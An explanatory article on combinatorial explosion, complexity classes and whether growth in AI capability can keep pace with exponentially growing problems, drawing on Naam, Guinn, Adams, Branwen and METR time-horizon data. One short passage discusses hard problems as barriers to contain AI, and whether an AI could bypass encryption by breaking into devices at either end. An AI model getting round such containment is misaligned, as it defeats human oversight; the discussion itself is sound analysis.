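# Whether real-world problems stay solvable as their dimensions multiply, and how fast AI capability must grow to keep pace

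## Dimensions, search spaces and exponential growth

Combinatorial explosion is the rapid growth in the number of possible states, plans or designs as a problem gains variables. A courier can make five stops in 120 different orders, few enough to write down. With twenty stops there are about 2.4 billion billion orders, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need 77 years to try them all. The number of possible timetables, molecules or circuit layouts grows in the same way.

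The effect matters to forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) because a solver that becomes far more powerful may still make little progress against numbers like these. Keith Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues that hard problems limit every solver, however clever. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, sets out an argument of this kind premise by premise and disputes almost all of it. Both use a few terms from computer science.

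### Dimensions and search spaces

A party host with thirty possible guests decides yes or no for each name. One name allows two guest lists, two names allow four, three allow eight, and thirty allow 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824. *Agent Design Space*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives the same figure for the number of states of the world that thirty true-or-false statements can describe.

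The dimension of a problem is the number of independent variables or choices needed to specify a state, plan or design. The party problem has thirty, one for each possible guest. The search space is the set of all candidate answers, here the billion or so guest lists. Doubling the number of possible guests to sixty doubles the dimension but squares the size of the search space, to about a billion billion lists. At a million lists a second, checking every list would take 17.9 minutes for thirty guests and 366 centuries for sixty, according to a table by Michael Garey and David Johnson reproduced in the University of British Columbia's *Understanding Time Complexity*. The Estonian commentator Kristjan Port writes in *OpenAI tehisaru kummutas eksponentsiaalse aja hüpoteesi* that with 266 guests there are more lists than atoms in the known universe.

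A choice can have more than two options. If the host also has six possible dates, the count goes up sixfold. A machine with thirty dials, each with ten settings, has 10³⁰ configurations.

A search space can be enormous even when each item in it is easy to describe. The same textbook considers black-and-white images of 30 by 30 pixels. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ such images, a number with 271 digits, so no program could hold a table listing the right letter of the alphabet for each. Programs can still recognize handwriting by picking out features such as line segments and mapping those to letters. The work needed to find an answer depends on how much of the space a solver has to visit rather than on how many possibilities the space contains.

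### Branching

Many plans are sequences of steps in which each choice opens up further choices. The branching factor, b, is the average number of options at each step. A plan of two steps can go b × b ways, and a plan of d steps can go bᵈ ways. With ten options at each of ten steps, there are ten billion paths.

The same textbook's *Direction of Search* points out that small cuts to the number of options or steps greatly reduce the number of paths. In this example, halving the options from ten to five leaves about 9.8 million paths, roughly a thousandth of the original number, while halving the number of steps leaves 100,000. Searching backwards from the goal as well as forwards from the start can achieve something like the second reduction, since two searches of five steps can meet in the middle.

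Different paths also often lead to the same place, and a solver can use this to avoid repeating work. In 1962 the mathematician Richard Bellman applied the idea to the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. The best way to finish a half-completed tour depends on which cities the salesman has visited and where he is now, but not on the order of the earlier visits. So Bellman's method keeps only the shortest route for each combination of visited cities and current city. For n cities it takes on the order of 2ⁿ × n² steps, whereas trying every tour means going through up to n! of them (n factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n). For twenty cities that is roughly 420 million steps instead of 2.4 billion billion tours, and a modern computer finishes in about a second. But the number of steps still grows exponentially, so sixty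 cities would take more than 100,000 years at a billion steps a second.

### Exponential and polynomial growth

Let n be the size of a problem, measured in guests, cities or decisions. A quantity like running time grows polynomially if it stays within a constant multiple of some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Doubling n then multiplies the quantity by a limited amount, about four for n² and eight for n³. A quantity grows exponentially if adding one to n multiplies it by a fixed amount, as when each extra guest doubles the number of possible guest lists. Factorials grow faster still, because the multiplier rises with n.

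The times in this table assume a billion steps a second, as do the course notes in Memorial University's *Worst-Case Time Complexity*.

| Steps needed | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n² | 100 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| n³ | 1,000 | 125,000 | 1 million (0.001 second) |
| 2ⁿ | 1,024 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ (13 days) | 1.3 × 10³⁰ (4 × 10¹¹ centuries) |
| n! | 3.6 million (0.004 second) | 3 × 10⁶⁴ (10⁴⁶ centuries) | 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ (3 × 10¹³⁹ centuries) |

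At n = 10, the rows hardly differ in practice. By n = 100, a cubic method still finishes instantly, but an exponential one is infeasible.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm, a fixed step-by-step procedure, solves it in a number of steps that is polynomial in the input size n. Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds proposed this dividing line in 1965. The line is rough, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives examples where it misleads. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but hopeless even at n = 2. One that takes 2^(n/1,000,000) steps is exponential, yet it needs only two steps when n is a million. Still, when people can reliably solve all the cases of a problem that matter to them, it is usually because someone has found a polynomial algorithm.

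Some functions grow faster than every polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. One example is 2 raised to the square root of n, which is only 1,024 at n = 100 and doesn't reach the 10³⁰ in the table's exponential row until n = 10,000. Such growth is called subexponential.

### Instances, worst cases and NP

In complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the computing resources needed to solve them, a problem is a general question whose inputs are left open, and an instance is that question with specific inputs. For example, "What is the shortest tour of these cities?" is a problem, and supplying a list of forty cities and the distances between them makes it an instance.

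The distinction matters because a single instance has no interesting difficulty of its own. Somebody could work out the answer beforehand and store it in a table for a computer to look up. Christopher Mole (2025), in *Computational Complexity*, gives this as the reason theorists usually measure a problem by its worst case, the instance of a given size that takes the most steps. But the worst case may be nothing like the cases people meet. Mole's example is the video game Tetris, where playing a known sequence of blocks as well as possible is hard in the worst case. Theorists proved this by building sequences that encode logic puzzles, so their proof does not establish how hard it is to play well on the random sequences that players actually get.

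Some problems have answers that are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* gives an example. Four hundred students apply for a hundred places in a dormitory, and the dean provides a list of pairs who must not both get in. A proposed selection is quick to check because a hundred students make only 4,950 pairs, and a computer can look up each one in the dean's list. But there are about 10⁹⁶ ways to choose a hundred students from four hundred, too many for any computer to ever go through. Nobody has found a shortcut that works quickly on every version of this problem, and nobody has proved that none exists.

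P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP (for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "non-polynomial") is the class in which every "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. For the question "is there an acceptable selection of a hundred students?", the evidence is the selection itself. Every problem in P is also in NP, since a computer can check a "yes" to a P problem by solving the problem again. The P versus NP question is whether the reverse also holds, so that everything easy to check is also easy to find. It was still open at the end of November 2026, according to Ya Libnan's *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026).

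A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently discovered in the early 1970s that such problems exist. In Mole's illustration, a computer can rewrite any question about whether three colours suffice for a map as a question about whether some route visits every station of a subway network exactly once. A fast algorithm for the subway problem would therefore also solve the map problem. Problems that are NP-hard and also lie in NP are called NP-complete.

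A small change in wording can move a problem into a different complexity class. "Is there a tour of these cities shorter than 1,000 kilometres?" is in NP, because anyone can check a proposed tour by adding up its length. Adding up the length doesn't answer "Is this the shortest tour?", because a shorter one might exist, and nobody knows a quick general way to rule that out.

An NP-hard problem does not necessarily take exponential time to solve. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for any NP-hard problem, but in October 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete logic problem, cannot be solved in subexponential time. The new algorithms are theoretical and, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi*, do not make software faster.

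### What capability means

Adams complains that "intelligence" has no technical definition from which anyone could derive a limit. Capability is a more modest notion. It covers what a solver can apply to a problem: the computation available, how efficiently the solver uses it, and how well the solver judges where to look.

Computation is the easiest to count, in steps or in processor time. Efficiency is how much searching each unit of computation can do. Specialised chips and tighter code raise it by a constant factor, and a better algorithm can raise it far more. For a list of a million items, a method that takes n² steps needs about 17 minutes at a billion steps a second, while one that takes n × log₂ n steps needs a fiftieth of a second. Faster hardware alone rarely gives such a large improvement, and it helps very little against exponential growth. The textbook chapter *Growth rates*,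 from Chalmers and the University of Gothenburg, calculates that a machine ten times faster lets a program that takes 2ⁿ steps handle problems of size 1,003 instead of 1,000 in the same time.

Judgement works differently, because it changes which candidates a solver examines. With ten options at each step, a solver that can examine a trillion plans can cover every twelve-step plan. A thousandfold increase in either computation or efficiency extends that to fifteen steps. If the solver can instead tell which two of the ten options are worth examining at each step, the original trillion plans are enough for thirty-nine steps.

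That gain depends on very good judgement. If a solver keeps the right option 99 times out of 100, and its errors at different steps are independent, it will still have the right plan after all thirty-nine steps only about two times in three. Judgement also has no agreed unit, so capability figures usually measure computation, adjusted for efficiency. Judgement shows up only indirectly, in how little of the search space a solver needed to visit.

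### Finding, predicting and achieving

Arguments about the limits of AI tend to conflate three questions: whether a solver can find an answer, whether it can predict an outcome, and whether it can reach a goal.

A search space contains every candidate solution to a problem. An acceptable guest list or a short tour may be among them, and the difficulty is finding it.

Prediction often involves no search. A weather-forecasting program starts from an estimate of today's atmosphere and applies the laws of physics one time step after another, without searching through all possible atmospheres. The forecast goes wrong when the estimate or the equations are slightly off and the error grows. An algorithm that solved every NP-hard problem quickly would not supply the measurements needed for a better estimate.

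Reaching a goal may not require a perfect answer or a forecast. The textbook's example is a thermostat, which switches the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is hot. With two thermostat states and three room states, it has only six combinations to handle. It cannot foresee who will open a window, but it responds to the cold air afterwards. People can also change the environment so that the hard problem never comes up. *Complexity no Bar to AI* mentions warehouse operators who put barcodes on the floor for robots that would otherwise struggle to find their way. The essay also quotes physicist Freeman Dyson's summary of a lecture on the weather that John von Neumann gave around 1950, which says that we shall predict stable processes and "all processes that are unstable we shall control."

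Conversely, being able to predict events or find the best plan does not guarantee control. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead but cannot change their timing. A general can find the best plan for every enemy move considered and still lose to one that was not. Control by correction also works only under certain conditions. The thermostat succeeds because its heater is strong enough and because a room that has cooled for five minutes is easy to warm up again. Where a mistake is irreversible or the correction arrives too late, the controller has to predict further ahead.

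## The argument that problems outgrow the solver

Several writers have used exponential growth to argue that AI will change the world less than many people hope or fear. Most of them were replying to the idea of a technological singularity, in which machines design better machines until they far surpass human abilities. In a well-known 1993 account, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge imagined the first smarter-than-human machine building a still smarter one in less time than it had taken to build the first, with each later step taking less time than the one before.

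### Self-improvement that slows down

In early 2014, the science fiction writer Ramez Naam objected in a post, *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, that most real problems do not scale linearly, so doubling the effort does not double the size of the problem one can solve. He followed it with a post on the mathematics. His main example is chemistry, where exact calculations remain infeasible for systems of more than a few electrons, even though computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the 1950s. If designing a mind is a problem of this kind, each generation of AI will improve on the last by less. In Naam's growth model, the gains die away unless difficulty rises almost linearly.

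Naam also pointed to Intel as a self-improving system that already exists. It uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, then uses those processors to design the next ones. This loop helped to sustain Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, but the time per doubling stayed roughly constant instead of shrinking. Naam thought the first smarter-than-human AI would have to compete with whole organisations like Intel, and would be more likely to get good job offers from them than to take over the world.

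Naam believes that people can build minds in software and that doing so would be "a big deal", but not a sudden one. William Hertling (2014) offered a mild rebuttal in *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*. He compared the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying quantities that nobody knows precisely. Opinion has not converged since. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from August 2026, covers both self-improvement that explodes and self-improvement that quickly fizzles out.

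### Limits to foresight

Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* summarises another argument, made by the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence and others, that starts from the world's unpredictability. The further ahead a planner looks, the more possible futures there are, and evaluating them takes exponentially more resources. Noise also builds up in the planner's model, so many kinds of forecast need exponentially more measurements to extend further ahead. They conclude that extra intelligence is of little use past some point.

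Sotala accepts that such limits exist but doubts that we can conclude much from them. A limit on prediction does not imply that humans are anywhere near it. Rockets are much faster than runners, even though the speed of light limits both. Nor does a limit on prediction imply that machines would take long to get from below the human level to well above it.

In *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, the computer scientist Curry Guinn (2020) extends the point about foresight to intelligence in general. Guinn argues that the main purpose of cognition is to predict the future and plan accordingly. In Guinn's account, a more intelligent agent foresees more, knows better how its actions would alter events, and picks actions more likely to reach its goals. Guinn accepts that computing power will keep growing exponentially and asks how much that growth would improve foresight.

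Guinn argues that greater capability helps little, for two reasons. The first is that small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system. In Guinn's calculation for one simple equation, measuring a million times more precisely made the forecast last only about 50% longer. The second is that the number of possible plans multiplies with each added step, which is why a thousandfold gain extended the twelve-step plans of the previous section only to fifteen steps. Guinn tested this with a chess program and found that once it was already searching deeply, searching further rarely changed its choice of move. Guinn did not expect neural networks to avoid the problem, since a network's learning curve flattens as training continues. But even when one network's curve is flat, a larger or differently built network might learn more.

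Guinn's paper concludes that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning, if at all. Guinn still expects them to take people's jobs, since clients will prefer an accountant who finds 3% better tax savings, and a program that can predict share prices five seconds further ahead than its rivals can dominate trading. But Guinn considers it unlikely that machines would manipulate or outwit humanity, because their lead would be modest and people could use other machines as tools against them.

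### Hard problems as walls

Some people who fear superintelligence want governments to halt AI research. Adams, who helped start the AI laboratory FAIR in 2013, thinks such extreme measures need a firmer basis than intuitions about how clever a machine could become. Complexity theory seems to him to offer that basis. Its results are about problems, so they cover every algorithm that a human or an AI might devise, on any computer built on known principles.

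Adams models the argument on cryptography, where an attacker without the key has to solve a hard problem to read an encrypted message, and being brilliant does not make the problem easy. Adams suggests that anyone who wants barriers around AI should build them from hard problems too. Even if nobody does, Adams argues, enough hard problems occur naturally to constrain AIs much as they constrain people. Adams admits that P ≠ NP is unproved and does not claim an exact correspondence between cryptography and AI safety.

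This argument has a gap because its two halves rely on different kinds of hardness. Adams's examples of natural hard problems (planning a route, satisfying a logical formula and packing a bag) are hard in the worst case, but a cipher has to be hard to break for practically every key that people use.

A perfect cipher would limit what an AI could do, but it would not protect a message that the AI could reach by other means. Gwern Branwen, who wrote *Complexity no Bar to AI*, debated this in a Reddit discussion of the paper with lazygraduatestudent, a user who studies complexity theory. The user imagined two people communicating over a wire, using machines that can only edit and encrypt text, and argued that a superintelligence could not read their messages without breaking the encryption or getting physical access to one of the machines, so it would not be omnipotent. Branwen replied that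 spies already get around strong encryption by breaking into the devices at either end, and that an AI could do the same.

### The argument in five steps

Solvable size here means the size of the largest problem a solver can finish in a fixed time.

1. Important tasks have search spaces that grow exponentially with the number of variables.
2. To do such a task well, a solver must in effect search that space.
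3. So even huge gains in capability bring only small gains in solvable size or foresight.
4. Small gains in solvable size or foresight have small effects on the world.
5. So an AI far more capable than any human would change little.

Few of these writers make the full argument. Guinn argues for the first three steps at length but then describes small gains that put people out of work, which is hard to reconcile with the fourth. Naam needs the third step to hold only for one task, designing better AI. Adams relies on hard problems being common and calculates no growth rates.

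Guinn's chaos argument also reaches the third step without the first two, because forecasting need not involve search. Showing that clever methods make exhaustive search unnecessary would therefore refute the argument about planning but not the one about forecasting.

### Branwen's reconstruction

*Complexity no Bar to AI* fills the gaps in Naam's argument, expanding it to eight steps. The first is that most tasks an intelligent agent faces belong to difficult complexity classes such as NP-hard. Agents can solve only small instances of such tasks, and the best agent can solve only slightly larger ones than the rest. Solving a slightly larger instance brings only a slightly greater reward, which has only small consequences in the long run. The remaining steps are that a single AI therefore has small long-term consequences, that all AIs together therefore do too, and that the arrival of AI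 therefore does as well.

Branwen considers this valid, in the sense that the conclusion would follow if the premises were true, but calls each of the first five premises "either questionable or false". The objections are independent of one another, and any one of them is supposed to be fatal:

- People rarely need an exact answer to the worst case, and they can often change the problem.
- Two agents facing the same exponential growth can still differ greatly in speed and resources.
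- A small lead can win a whole contest.
- Small leads build up over time.
- AIs can be numerous, because copying one is cheap.

The same essay discusses technologist Nathan Myhrvold's remark that mathematicians need not fear for their jobs because some mathematical problems will always be difficult for computers. Myhrvold cited chess and Go as things AI could already do. Branwen points out that these games are computationally hard in the same sense as the problems Myhrvold expected to protect mathematicians' jobs.

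One false premise is enough to defeat the argument as a proof, but some of its premises can be partly true. If half of all important tasks were easy, the argument would no longer cover AI in general but would still apply to the other half. Refuting the argument also does not show that AI will have large effects, since something else might keep them small. Branwen concludes that complexity classes offer little guidance either way. A serious estimate of AI's limits would have to work out how efficiently a system uses data and computation, how that efficiency translates into performance on a wide range of tasks, what further resources the system could obtain, and what economic, military or social results would follow.

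### Complexity as a rule of thumb

*10 quick takes about AGI*, a LessWrong post, goes further and denies that complexity theory has any practical bearing on the limits of AI. Even if a problem is NP-hard, a solver may handle a particular instance by exploiting some regularity in it, or avoid the problem altogether.

That is true, but complexity results are stronger evidence than it suggests. Knowing that a task can be done in n × log n steps is good reason to expect it to be easy, and the lack of a known efficient method for simulating quantum systems is good reason to expect trouble there. Such guesses are sometimes wrong in both directions, but they are more reliable when the result is about typical instances and approximate answers instead of worst cases and exact ones. lazygraduatestudent similarly argues that the usual caveats are sound and well known, but that many problems are hard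 in practice and also have theoretical reasons for being hard.

*Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI*, another LessWrong post, points out that everyday tasks such as seating wedding guests, packing a suitcase under a weight limit and scheduling exams so that no student has two at once are NP-hard in their general form. Language models do better on hard tasks when they spend longer thinking, but each further improvement takes a multiple of the previous effort, and users can double the effort only so many times. The post mostly agrees with Branwen and describes complexity as a "soft limit" that applies in some circumstances.

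One commenter answered that people pack a suitcase by putting things in until it is full and then deciding what to leave behind, rather than by finding the best possible combination. A language model that needed a better answer could hand the problem to a specialised program. The post's author replied that the spreadsheet such a program needs can be difficult to fill in, because packing also requires judging what one will want on the trip. That difficulty is real but unrelated to NP-hardness.

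### What would confirm or refute each step

**Important tasks have exponentially large search spaces.** Counting the possibilities would confirm this for almost any task with many independent choices. Establishing which tasks are important is harder. A survey could weight tasks by the money or lives that depend on them and record how many variables interact in each. This step of the argument would fail if most of the weight fell on tasks whose variables people can settle one at a time, such as a simple household budget.

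**A solver must in effect search the space.** This step can be tested by measuring how much of the space successful solvers examine. If they find good answers after examining a tiny fraction of the candidates, and that fraction keeps shrinking as problems grow, the step is false for those problems. *10 quick takes about AGI* gives the design of engines and computer processors as an example, since engineers succeed without trying designs at random. A task on which nobody can do much better than trial and error, despite long effort, would confirm the step. Cipher designers hope that guessing a key is such a task.

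Human experts can sometimes recognize what to do without searching through options. Sotala reports a case from the psychologist Gary Klein in which a fire crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little result. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out, and moments later the floor collapsed into a burning basement that he had not known was there. He had reacted to a fire that was too hot and too quiet for an ordinary kitchen fire, without comparing possible plans. But the reliability of such recognition varies by profession. In a classification that Sotala cites, weather forecasters and chess masters perform well while stockbrokers and clinical psychologists perform badly, partly because the first two learn of their mistakes more quickly and clearly. If machines depend on feedback in the same way, they should be able to replace search with recognition in some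 fields much sooner than in others.

**Huge gains in capability bring small gains in solvable size or foresight.** Researchers could test this step by repeatedly doubling a solver's computation and recording the largest problem it finishes in an hour. The step holds if each doubling adds the same few variables, but fails if each doubling increases the solvable size by a fixed percentage. They would need to repeat the test with better algorithms, because a new method can change how solvable size grows with computation. For forecasting, they could record how much further ahead forecasts remain useful as measurements and models improve.

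The argument also needs to quantify what counts as a "small" gain. Branwen notes that well-written code and specialised chips can make a program faster by several orders of magnitude, and that a powerful agent can acquire more computers. Doubling the size of problem one can solve is hard to call a small gain. *Intelligence Scales as the Logarithm of Compute and Data* proposes that the chance of success at a given task follows an S-shaped curve as the logarithm of computation rises. On this model, a tenfold increase in computation might do almost nothing for a solver at the bottom of the curve but turn frequent failure into frequent success for one in the middle. A commenter on the post objected that the returns to intelligence differ too much between tasks for any single rule, and that some tasks are close to impossible below a certain level of intelligence. Settling this would require measuring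 the curves for many tasks.

**Small gains have small effects.** Evidence on this step has to come from outcomes, such as the results of competitions. By Guinn's own estimate, a chess player who finds a better move than the opponent 5% of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60 to 70% of games. Branwen adds that a program that beats the world champion in 94% of games would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. But a delivery firm without rivals that shortens its routes by 1% saves only about 1% of its fuel. The step could therefore be true in some settings and false in others. A test would have to follow agents with a slight advantage for long enough to see whether the advantage grows, persists or disappears.

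How hard a problem is also depends on what counts as success. lazygraduatestudent observes that working out exactly who would win from a random Go position may be beyond any computer we could ever build, but a program can beat people at Go without doing that. Winning a contest only requires being better than the opponent, even if both players are far from perfect. In a parable in Branwen's essay, a worm with 302 neurons argues that a worm with a thousand would gain almost nothing, because mazes get exponentially harder as they grow. The parable ends a week later, when a steamroller flattens the compost heap to make way for houses.

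**A far more capable AI would change little.** Testing this conclusion requires looking at the combined effect of all AIs, because many copies of a system may achieve what one cannot. Producing a human Go champion takes more than fifteen years of training and a pool of millions of children, whereas a trained Go program can simply be copied to another computer. It would be strong evidence for the conclusion if machines that far outperformed people at prediction and planning had been in wide use for years, yet economic output, research and the balance of power between states had barely changed. Investigators would first have to rule out other explanations, such as laws that keep the machines out of important jobs or firms that are slow to adopt them.

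## How fast capability must grow to keep pace

How much a gain in capability helps depends on how fast the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Let T(n) be the number of steps a solver needs for a problem of size n. If the solver can take at most C steps, its solvable size is the largest n for which T(n) ≤ C, so solvable size is the inverse of T. A million steps are enough for n = 1,000 if T(n) = n², but only for n = 19 if T(n) = 2ⁿ.

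### What a fixed rate of improvement buys

Suppose capability, measured as computation adjusted for efficiency, grows fourfold every year. If the work needed to solve a problem with n variables grows as 2ⁿ, each extra variable doubles the work, so the solver can handle two more variables each year. If the work grows as 1.3ⁿ, each variable adds only 30%, and the solver gains about 5.3 variables a year (log 4 divided by log 1.3). If the work grows polynomially, the solvable size grows by a constant factor each year instead of a constant number of variables. That factor is about 1.6 (the cube root of four) for n³ and 2 for n².

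The table follows a solver that can handle 50 variables today and becomes about a million times more capable over ten years.

| Cost | Gain in the first year | Solvable size after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | 2 variables | 70 |
| 1.3ⁿ | 5.3 variables | 103 |
| 2^√n | 32 variables | 733 |
| n³ | 29 variables | 5,080 |
| n² | 50 variables | 51,200 |

The subexponential cost 2^√n starts out slightly better than the cubic one and ends up far behind it.

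Whether two variables a year is too slow depends on how quickly the problems grow. If a problem with n variables takes 2ⁿ steps to solve, capability has to double every year to keep pace with one added variable a year, and grow 1,024-fold every year to keep pace with ten. Both rates are steep, but they are still exponential. If the number of variables doubles each year, the exponent doubles too, so the solver has to square its capability annually. Starting from 50 variables, the steps needed rise from about 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ after one year and 10⁶⁰ after two. No fixed rate of exponential growth keeps up with that for long. If the number of steps instead grows with the cube of the number of variables, the same yearly doubling in size needs only an eightfold gain in capability. If it grows with the square, the original fourfold gain is enough.

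The number of transistors on a computer chip, and so the size of the design problem, doubled about every two years for decades, and engineers kept designing chips. If each added transistor had doubled the work of designing a chip, they could not have got beyond about a hundred transistors.

### Better methods against more computation

If solving a problem with n variables takes bⁿ steps, then C steps can solve problems with up to log C / log b variables. The solvable size therefore grows only with the logarithm of computation, whereas lowering b increases it by the same percentage however much computation is available. Cutting b from 2 to 1.3 makes the solvable size 2.6 times as large, raising it from 50 variables to 132, for example. Reaching 132 variables with the old method would take about 5 × 10²⁴ times as much computation, which would take 41 years to reach if available computation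 grew fourfold a year.

Lowering an exponent helps in a similar way. In 10¹⁵ steps, a method that takes n³ steps can solve a problem of size 100,000, while one that takes n² steps can solve a problem of size 32 million. To solve the larger problem, the cubic method would need about 32 million times as much computation, or more than twelve years of growth at fourfold a year.

Better methods can have large overheads, and *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that this often makes a simple algorithm with worse growth faster in practice. If the 1.3ⁿ method takes a million times as many steps as the formula suggests, it is slower than the 2ⁿ method on problems with fewer than about 32 variables. With the budget that the 2ⁿ method needs for 50 variables, it can handle 79 instead of the 132 it could handle without the overhead, which is still a large improvement.

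The same essay objects that Naam assumes fixed resources, when a powerful AI might manage "a few dozen doublings" of its computation. The strength of this objection depends on how quickly the required computation grows with the number of variables, n. Thirty-six doublings add 36 variables to the largest solvable problem if the computation grows as 2ⁿ, but multiply its size by 262,144 if it grows as n². Better algorithms would help more than extra computation in either case, but nobody can schedule their discovery, and for some problems none may exist.

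### Computing power and results in five fields

For most practical work, no formula for T(n) is known, so the relation between computing power and results has to be estimated from records of both. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected such records for two games and three practical applications. For each, they plotted performance against the logarithm of computing power and fitted a straight line. The line's slope is the gain in performance that went with each tenfold increase in computing power.

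| Field | Observations | Gain per tenfold increase in computing power | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs, 1957–2019 | 31 | 242 Elo points (a rating of playing strength) | 88% |
| Go programs since 1990 | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| US temperature forecasts three days ahead | 22 | error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% |
| Protein-structure prediction | 5 | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy score | 87% |
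| BP's offshore exploratory drilling | 33 | success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% |

In all five cases, computing power had to multiply for performance to rise by a fixed amount. This seems to fit the prediction from the argument about hard problems, and in chess it happens because the possible moves branch. The engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, had planned on gaining about 200 rating points for each tenfold increase in computing power.

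The weather figures show that such a pattern can arise without any search. Forecasting programs divide the atmosphere into boxes, and halving the size of the boxes in all three dimensions takes eight times the computation, so computation grows as the cube of the resolution. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts went from boxes 210 kilometres wide in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016, which by that rule takes about 13,000 times the computation. This growth is polynomial, but each further increase in resolution improves accuracy less, partly because errors grow as the forecast runs. If computing stops getting cheaper, each further third of a degree of accuracy will need a computer ten times as expensive as the last.

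The slopes are less certain than they look from the percentages. Programmers improved their algorithms over the same decades in which computers got faster, so the slopes fitted to computing power include some of the gains from better algorithms. A modern chess program running on a 1994 desktop computer would have played at Kasparov's level, years before Deep Blue reached that level on a supercomputer. Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim on engineers' experiments rather than on the statistics. For instance, American forecasters let a one-hour calculation run for two hours to see what they would gain from a computer twice as fast.

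The oil result comes from a single company. Thompson and colleagues dropped ExxonMobil and Total for lack of data, and Chevron because its success rate jumped implausibly between 0 and 100%. A gain of 43 points per tenfold increase also can't continue for long, since three more such increases would take any success rate past 100%.

### What later methods did to the curves

A new method can raise a field's performance above its earlier trend. Go programs improved sharply after 2006, when programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, which samples how games might continue in order to concentrate on promising moves. AlphaGo later added neural networks that evaluate positions and suggest moves, and beat a professional in 2015. These changes in method may be one reason computing power explains only half the variation in Go programs' performance.

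Two of the five protein systems are the neural networks AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2, so the line through the five results reflects both a change of method and an increase in computation. Running an older program on a machine ten times as fast would not necessarily have gained 6.7 points.

In weather forecasting, neural networks have moved most of the computation from forecasting to training. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, was trained on about four decades of past weather and produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one specialised chip. Conventional models need a supercomputer for each forecast. GraphCast still depends on them indirectly, because they helped to reconstruct that weather record. But once a network is trained, T(n) for each new forecast excludes the computation used in training, so a curve of accuracy against computation per forecast shifts abruptly.

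### Long tasks

The length of task that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person, has been multiplying. If an AI had to search through the possible sequences of actions, that length would grow by only a few actions a year, because a task that takes twice as long involves roughly twice as many actions, which squares the number of possible sequences.

The standard measure is the 50% time horizon, developed by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that a system has an even chance of completing, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR times skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve of success against task length. The horizon measures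 task difficulty, and agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than the experts.

In January, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon at 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4, from 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the best public models had reached 27 hours on new and harder tasks by November 2026. They also found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year.

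Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. If each additional minute of work had doubled the capability required, going from one hour to 27 would have taken about 10⁴⁷⁰ times as much. The one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks, but no correction for that could offset a factor this large.

### A constant rate of failure

In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple model that would explain why horizons can grow like this. In the model, an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), where h is its 50% horizon. The formula has the same form as the one for radioactive decay, with h as the half-life.

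With h at 27 hours, the agent fails at a rate of about 2.6% an hour. It completes a 27-hour task (more than three working days) 50% of the time, an 8.7-hour task 80% of the time, and a 4.1-hour task 90% of the time. For 99% reliability, the task can be no longer than 27 hours × log₂(1/0.99), or about 23 minutes.

In this model, an agent only has to halve its failure rate per step to handle tasks twice as long just as reliably. A task of 100 steps with ten options at each has 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, and an agent that succeeds half the time makes a fatal mistake at about 0.69% of steps. A task of 200 steps has 10²⁰⁰ sequences, but the agent will still succeed half the time if it cuts its fatal mistakes to about 0.35% of steps. The extra sequences don't matter because the agent never goes through them. It only has to choose well enough at each step, or notice a bad choice in time to undo it.

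The model does not specify how much capability it takes to halve the failure rate. If each halving takes a fixed multiple of computation, the horizon grows as a power of computation, as solvable size does when the computation required is polynomial in size. If each halving takes a larger multiple than the last, repeated doublings of computation lengthen the horizon by smaller and smaller factors. Some failures may have causes that more computation cannot remove, such as instructions that leave out a crucial fact. An agent with at least a 1% chance of failing each hour for such reasons could never have a horizon above 69 hours.

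### How well the model fits

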